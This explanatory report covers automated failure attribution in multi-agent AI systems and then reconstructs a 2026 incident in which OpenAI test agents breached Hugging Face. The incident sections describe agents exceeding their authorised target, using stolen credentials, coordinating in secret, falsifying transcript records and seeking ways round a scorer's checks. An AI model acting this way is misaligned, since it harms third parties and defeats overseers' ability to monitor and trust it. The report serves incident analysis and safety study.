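The paper tests three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels as the error. In binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

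*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on TraceElephant, its own set of 220 failure logs. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures when the model also received the right answer to the task. The costs are for a 29-step log with steps of equal length.

| Method | Calls to the model | Steps of text it reads | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
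| All at once | 1 | 29 | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | Up to 29 | Up to 435 | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | About 5 | About 58 | 38.9% | 12.9% |

The method that was cheapest to run was also the most accurate. Binary search can't recover from an early wrong choice. If each of five choices is right 80% of the time, all five are right only 33% of the time. The step-by-step method can stop too early because each harmless step it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

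Naming the agent at fault is much easier than naming the step where it went wrong. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o with the all-at-once method names the right agent in 59.8% of Who&When's hand-crafted logs and the right step in 6.9%. In the chair log, a model that picked the delivery charge at step 4 as the error would get credit for naming the searcher, although that charge was correct. An engineer who trusted this answer would check the delivery charge instead of the searcher's actual mistake.

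### Scores since 2025

Newer models score considerably higher. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) collects earlier results and compares them with rules that ignore the log's content, such as always naming the last step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models released in 2026.

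| Source of the result | Right step, algorithm-generated logs | Right step, hand-crafted logs |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule that ignores content | 16% (always first) | 12% (always last) |
| Original Who&When paper, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best published result in Naagarajan and Streif's comparison | 52% | 28% |
| Best model in Zheng and colleagues' test | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

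On the hand-crafted logs, the original result was worse than always naming the last step. The later improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, so they apparently used only 63 and 28 logs, about half of each set. With 28 logs, 39.3% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 comes from a single log. Zheng and colleagues also seem to have used the step-by-step method, which may understate what these models can do.

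Some studies also give the model the right answer to the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this raised one method's step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3%. The contents of the log matter more. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not what it read, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. If the chair log left out the catalogue page, nobody could see that £80 was last year's price. When Chen and colleagues added the agents' inputs and a description of the system to their logs, the same method's step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

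Zheng and colleagues suspect that models have more of the information needed to find the decisive error than their answers show. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the error from a model's activations at each step. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the probe found it in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting methods. The probe had an advantage because it trained on labelled logs and could learn what Who&When's errors usually look like. A second technique, which used the model's attention to steer its answer, reached 30.2%.

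### Learning from planted errors

Training a specialist model takes far more than 184 labelled logs. *AgenTracer* generates its labels automatically by replaying failed runs with corrections and planting errors in other runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the tracer began as an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters and was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 such failures. *AgenTracer* reports that the tracer beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

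*Who&When Pro* uses planted errors on a larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replay a successful run up to a chosen step, plant an error there and let the agents continue. They keep the run only if it then fails, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gives better evidence of cause than a person's reading of a log, because the creators know which change came before the failure.

A planted error may leave marks that a natural one wouldn't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, was correct 58.8% of the time.

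Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error, these models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without the fine-tuning lost at most nine. The fine-tuned models had mostly learned where the text stopped, but a developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have chosen one of them as a tracer.

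The problem also affects comparisons on AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A word-counting classifier that considers each turn on its own found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Because of the mix in the test set, both scored 50.3% overall, although GPT-4.1 would be much more useful for real failures. Xu and Gao didn't test AgenTracer, but its training data also include planted errors, so it needs the same check.

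### Replay with a corrected step

Whether a step is the decisive error depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected, but most methods only read the log and guess. An engineer with access to the system can correct the step and re-run the rest. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a method that proposed candidate steps and then checked them by re-running the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. This gain is small compared with that from recording more of what the agents received.

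Replay is also harder than it seems. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists several methods that resume a run after a change, such as DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay, and finds no report of how often an unchanged replay matches the original run for any of them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored run diverged from the original in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The restored copies all matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched the original.

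The consequences for attribution are unclear, because they used a fixed script instead of a language model and the final results never changed. A company that uses a model over the internet often can't control its randomness, but it can run each version many times. Suppose the chair team is resumed from just before step 3 ten times without any correction, and it finds the right total three times because the searcher sometimes opens this year's catalogue. Ten successes in ten corrected runs would then be strong evidence that step 3 mattered, while one success after a correction would be weak evidence.

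### Do people agree on the decisive step?

Researchers measure agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the first round of labeling TraceElephant's logs, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 for the critical step in customer-service runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming runs that averaged 120. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports 0.929 on the broader question of whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure.

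Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, found much less agreement when they let three experts mark as many steps as they liked in each of 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreement came from different ideas of a good plan. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. But the experts could also differ because one marked more steps than another, so these figures don't show that they would have disagreed about the most important step.

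Therefore, In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the steps by number of expert votes, with 1 being a perfect ranking. On the hand-crafted logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. The researchers argue that models seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That is part of the explanation, but 0.44 is still far from a perfect ranking. Combining models from different companies raised the score slightly, to about 0.50.

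### When there is no single decisive step

Benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. TraceElephant uses the point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each agent's duties into account. In the chair log, if the checker's job included verifying the catalogue's date, the team could still have recovered until step 6. TraceElephant would then attribute the failure to the checker, while Who&When would attribute it to the searcher, so the same answer could be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

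Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline and a shop. They looked for a point of no return in each run, which is the first change to the database that made the customer's goal impossible. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, contained one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still possible. The share of failed runs with a point of no return ranged from 0% to 87.4% across the other agents and benchmarks they checked.

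For the runs without such a point, the dataset labels the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On one agent's runs in the shop, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, so a high score there may show only that a method has learned the labelling rule. The failures outside the 11.1% may still have had a cause. Under Who&When's definition, giving up could itself be the decisive error if the agent would have succeeded by continuing.

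Two independent errors are a problem for both definitions. Suppose the delivery charge at step 4 was also out of date and should have been £120. The correct total is then £3,720. Correcting only the chair price gives £3,700, and correcting only the delivery charge gives £3,320. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so no step is decisive in Who&When's sense.

*DCFA* (2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. Here that is step 3, because correcting it removes £400 of the £420 error. This works when an outcome can be more or less wrong. If the buyer's system only records totals as right or wrong, either correction alone leaves the total "wrong", and the engineer has to correct the two steps together to find that both matter.

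### Tracing an answer to a passage

Knowing that the run went wrong at step 3 doesn't explain why the searcher reported £80. The cause may be something it read, such as an old document or a web page with a planted instruction. An investigator can remove passages from the input and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. This works for both accidental and deliberate errors because the test depends only on a passage's effect.

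The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and reprocesses almost the whole input each time. For 1,000 passages of 100 tokens each, that means processing about 100 million tokens to explain a single answer.

*ContextCite* (2024) reduces the number of calculations by removing many passages at once:

1. It chooses a random set of passages to keep, usually about half.
2. It calculates the probability p that the model would give its original answer from only those passages.
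3. It converts p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and repeats the process with other random sets.
4. It fits a linear surrogate, a simple model that predicts the logit by adding up one weight for each passage it keeps.

A passage's weight is its share of responsibility for the answer. The fitting method, Lasso, sets most weights to zero, which suits the common case where only a few passages matter. In one example, *ContextCite* used 32 calculations for an input of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98. The paper also found that linear surrogates often predicted the effect of new removals quite well.

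Suppose last year's catalogue and a reseller's page both give the price as £80, and either is enough for the searcher to report it:

| Passages kept | Probability of "£80" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Catalogue only | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Reseller only | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, because removing either one changes nothing. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the price came from the model's training. *ContextCite* does better because some of its random sets leave out both. The average logit is 2.2 with the catalogue and 0 without it, so the catalogue and the reseller's page each get a weight of about 2.2. Shapley shares would also divide the credit equally, but *TracLLM* (2025) warns that they can take a lot of computation on long inputs.

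The weights are still misleading in one respect, because a linear surrogate adds up separate effects and can't represent "either one is enough". It wrongly predicts that deleting the catalogue alone would make £80 less likely. The weights also shrink as the number of copies grows. A passage that was solely responsible would get 4.4, but if five passages each sufficed, each would get only about 0.3, because a random set rarely leaves out all of the other four. Removing the top-ranked passages together, and then separately, is therefore worth doing before deciding which to correct.

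*TracLLM* uses a search instead of a surrogate. It divides the input into groups of passages, scores each group's contribution, discards the low-scoring groups and splits the rest until single passages remain. With 1,000 passages, starting from ten groups and keeping the best five in each round, this takes about 80 scores. *TracLLM* reports that it effectively identifies the texts responsible for an answer, and suggests using it after attacks to find planted instructions. When either of two passages is enough to produce the answer and they are in different groups, a search that scores groups by removing them one at a time may give both groups zero and discard them in the first round. Scoring each group by how likely the answer is from that group alone would keep both.

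*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, partly by substituting a smaller model for the original. It balanced speed and accuracy better than earlier methods, including *ContextCite*, although smaller substitutes were less accurate. But it measures accuracy by how closely a method matches full leave-one-out, so a method could score perfectly and still miss both pages that gave the £80 price.

This problem is common with agents because they repeat each other. By step 5, the calculator's input may contain both the old catalogue page and the searcher's message that a chair costs £80. Removing the page would not change the total, because the message would still supply the price. An investigator who tested only that step would wrongly conclude that the catalogue was not the cause. They would first have to trace the £3,300 to the searcher's message, then remove the catalogue from what the searcher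 read at step 3.

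## Tracing an intrusion to AI agents: Hugging Face, July 2026

The victim of an attack starts without the log that an engineer would search to find where an agent went wrong, and may not know that an agent was involved. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking ability, but neither company knew of the connection until 20 July.

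### How two companies matched their records

According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the compromise. Hugging Face then used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

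Two signs suggested that AI agents carried out the attack. The attacker ran many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and seemed to be using a framework built for security-research agents. The framework is stronger evidence, since ordinary scripts can also produce thousands of actions. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous system had driven the attack "end to end", but it published little evidence that no person was directing the agents. It didn't know which language model the agents used, but suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. It reported the attack to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach only to an "AI agent framework".

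OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of its security tools raised an alert about unusual account activity in its research network. Staff traced this to ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and saw no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that three matches changed this the next day:

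- Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. When they alerted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them after the attack.
- The same storage account had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So had the network name of Artifactory, the OpenAI server that supplied its agents with software packages.

A shared credential alone would be weak evidence, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where anyone could have copied them. The storage account and the server name are much harder to explain by coincidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) notes the irony that OpenAI discovered its own role by asking for credentials to be revoked. If the two companies had compared server names on 17 July, they might have found the connection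 three days earlier.

| Records | Who had them | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Server logs | Hugging Face | Which systems and data the attacker reached, and when |
| Logs from an outside sandbox the agents used | Hugging Face, which recovered them | The agents' commands and their submissions to an evaluation |
| Artifactory logs and stored messages | OpenAI | How the agents reached the internet and each other |
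| Transcripts with the agents' written reasoning | OpenAI, which later shared about 1,300 | Which model acted, on which task, and the reasons it wrote down |

Hugging Face later matched the sandbox logs with its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. These records are good evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show what they had been asked to do.

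### Which systems acted?

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

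They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

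To check whether they had the right transcripts, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Even if all 100 had matched, a sample that small could not rule out that up to 3% of the messages came from elsewhere, so they allow for a small contribution from other models. They also relied on OpenAI for the data. Hugging Face's records independently confirm the link to OpenAI, but not the split between the two models.

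### Which evaluation were they running in?

The answer to this question is almost as certain, because the transcripts include the original instructions. Nearly all the agents had ExploitGym tasks, which required them to use only one specified flaw in one target program.

This evidence is slightly circular, because OpenAI found most of the transcripts by searching ExploitGym runs, which would have missed agents from other evaluations. The check on 100 messages mostly removes this worry, since a large group of such agents would have left many messages without a matching transcript.

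Hugging Face had a harder time with its own records. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its description of third parties to say that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the outside sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a similar benchmark, so anyone who relied on that label could have blamed the wrong people.

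### Why did they attack Hugging Face?

The reports disagree on which goal best explains the agents' actions. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly sought information about the scorer, the program that would grade them.

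Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. Within hours, they worked out how the benchmark generated its "flags", the secret strings an agent submits to prove success, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. They spent days looking for a way around this check.

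OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An investigator who inferred their motive only from what would have helped them could not have explained this behaviour. The mistaken belief behind it appears in the agents' written reasoning, which is a good reason to keep and read such reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues then tried to measure the agents' motives. They took 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, and had GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and label the reason or reasons each one gave for joining.

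| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Reach the scorer or learn about it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent had both of the top two reasons, so these counts barely help distinguish the two explanations. When GPT-5.6 Sol was limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% of the agents with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or earlier attempts. That gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 100, but the labels may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to inspect them closely, and they point out that an agent might seek records of earlier attempts in order to learn about the scorer.

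The sample also leaves out the agents that started the search two days earlier, when one agent came across a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks and suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. The evidence is therefore strong that the agents attacked to pass their test, but only moderate that they prioritized the scorer over solutions.

Some evidence for the broader conclusion doesn't depend on written reasoning. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is consistent with agents turning to cheating when they got stuck. But hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

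### How far written reasoning can support a motive

The agents were often blunt about exceeding their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but said it was continuing because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. Such statements are good evidence that the models could recognise the limits they were breaking, but weaker evidence of why they broke them, because the reason a model writes down may not be what determines its behaviour.

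Researchers could test a stated motive by changing the belief behind it. They could tell new agents that the scorer checks only the flag, give them the same impossible tasks, and count how many still attack outside systems. If the attacks stopped, the belief about the scorer probably mattered. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

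The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. Agents developed ways to make the record show a different command or output from the real one, in order to fool a scorer they imagined. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsifications. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, which affected the record of actions and not the reasoning, but more skilful falsifications would be harder to find.

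Another weakness is that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of computing. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and models still struggle to find the decisive error in logs of a few dozen steps. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A follow-up analysis suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the action.

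This matters most for findings that something was rare or absent. GPT-5.6 Sol found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to hiding from automated checks. That is consistent with what Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune: the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that their analyst missed or concealed worse cases.

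### From motive to training

A motive during the test doesn't explain why the models were ready to act on it. To find an origin in training, OpenAI searched old runs for similar behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common as training went on, and some of these attempts earned a reward. In May, agents had also begun leaving each other notes in Artifactory. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which models use an approved tool to work together.

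This is plausible, but most of the evidence is co-occurrence. OpenAI doesn't report training a version of the model without the faulty rewards, the kind of test that made the OLMo 2 result convincing. It did run an experiment that replaced the bare test setup with the software and system prompt from its commercial products, and attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary results. The bare setup was therefore probably one origin, although the experiment can't separate the effects of the software and the prompt because it changed both together.

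OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on a scope that did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists that question among those METR wants an independent inquiry to answer, and adds that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Where ranking and reporting failed

OpenAI had traced similar activity to its source two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning in the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

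A second warning followed on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had caused an Artifactory outage. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and they rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents set up new message boards the next day. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, although another internal team had noticed some of these messages in late May.

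The tracing worked in June, but the ranking failed. The alert probably looked like a nuisance because no outside company had reported harm and the agents were supposed to be hacking something. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, it would have been more useful to ask what the same event could do under worse conditions. The information also didn't get from the people who had seen the message board to the people who could stop the tests.

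OpenAI now has software that monitors its models' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is based on a known incident, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise. If there are many, the 30-minute rule will either halt a lot of research or cause alarm fatigue.

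Hugging Face also had a gap in its alerting. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and told the public the next day. It took much longer to report another case. On 18 June, its agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery.

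The Medicare access came nine days before the June alert and went undetected throughout the July response. Reporting then added a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks. The dates alone can't show whether OpenAI had ranked the access as minor or was still working out what had happened. Hugging Face had already found its intrusion and published a statement, so OpenAI could compare its records with that statement. The Australian government had to rely on OpenAI to tell it about the access. The outside investigators' assignment began on 26 June, too late to include the Medicare access.

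### When a person is behind the agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic had the attackers' account records and conversations, which were strong evidence of what Claude had done but much weaker evidence of who was using it, because attackers can use false names and rented servers. To identify them, investigators usually have to compare the servers, tools and targets with those of earlier campaigns.

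Anthropic's public report left out the technical indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that would have let others make that comparison. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticised the omission. The attribution may well be right, but outsiders had to accept Anthropic's judgement. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer held separate records that agreed, and the developer accepted blame, which made its account more credible.

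### Agent identifiers and retained logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues assess two remedies in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An agent identifier shows other parties which agent they are dealing with, and possibly who runs it. An activity log records what the agent did. If the requests to Hugging Face had carried an OpenAI identifier, its staff could have called OpenAI as soon as they found the intrusion.

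An agent that uses stolen credentials would probably leave out such a label or use someone else's. The network that carries its requests would have to attach the label instead, and the label would have to stay attached when the agent passes through another company's computer, as these agents did. Inside OpenAI, a more modest step would have been to give research runs separate Artifactory credentials. Many runs shared one until early July, which made it harder to tell from a login which agent was responsible.

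The agents had the same problem on their message board. After one accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but somebody still has to vouch for who that holder is. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

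The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check them against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Restarts had erased parts of many transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, so nobody can be certain that the agents hadn't altered it. A log should therefore record the time of every action and be stored where the agent can't change it.

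The main objection to both remedies is privacy. A customer's agent may handle medical questions or business documents, and a permanent identifier would let websites link everything that customer's agent does. Developers could reduce the risk by using identifiers that change often and that only they can trace to a customer, and by deleting ordinary logs after a fixed period unless someone reports an incident. But a short period would have been a problem in the Medicare case, where at least six weeks passed before OpenAI discovered the access.

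Privacy is a much weaker objection for internal tests like ExploitGym, which have no customers. The obstacle there was commercial secrecy. OpenAI let the outside investigators publish only thirty of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in their private report. One reader, commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called such terms extremely restrictive. The reader wants investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wants the law to require this for sufficiently severe incidents if companies don't offer it.
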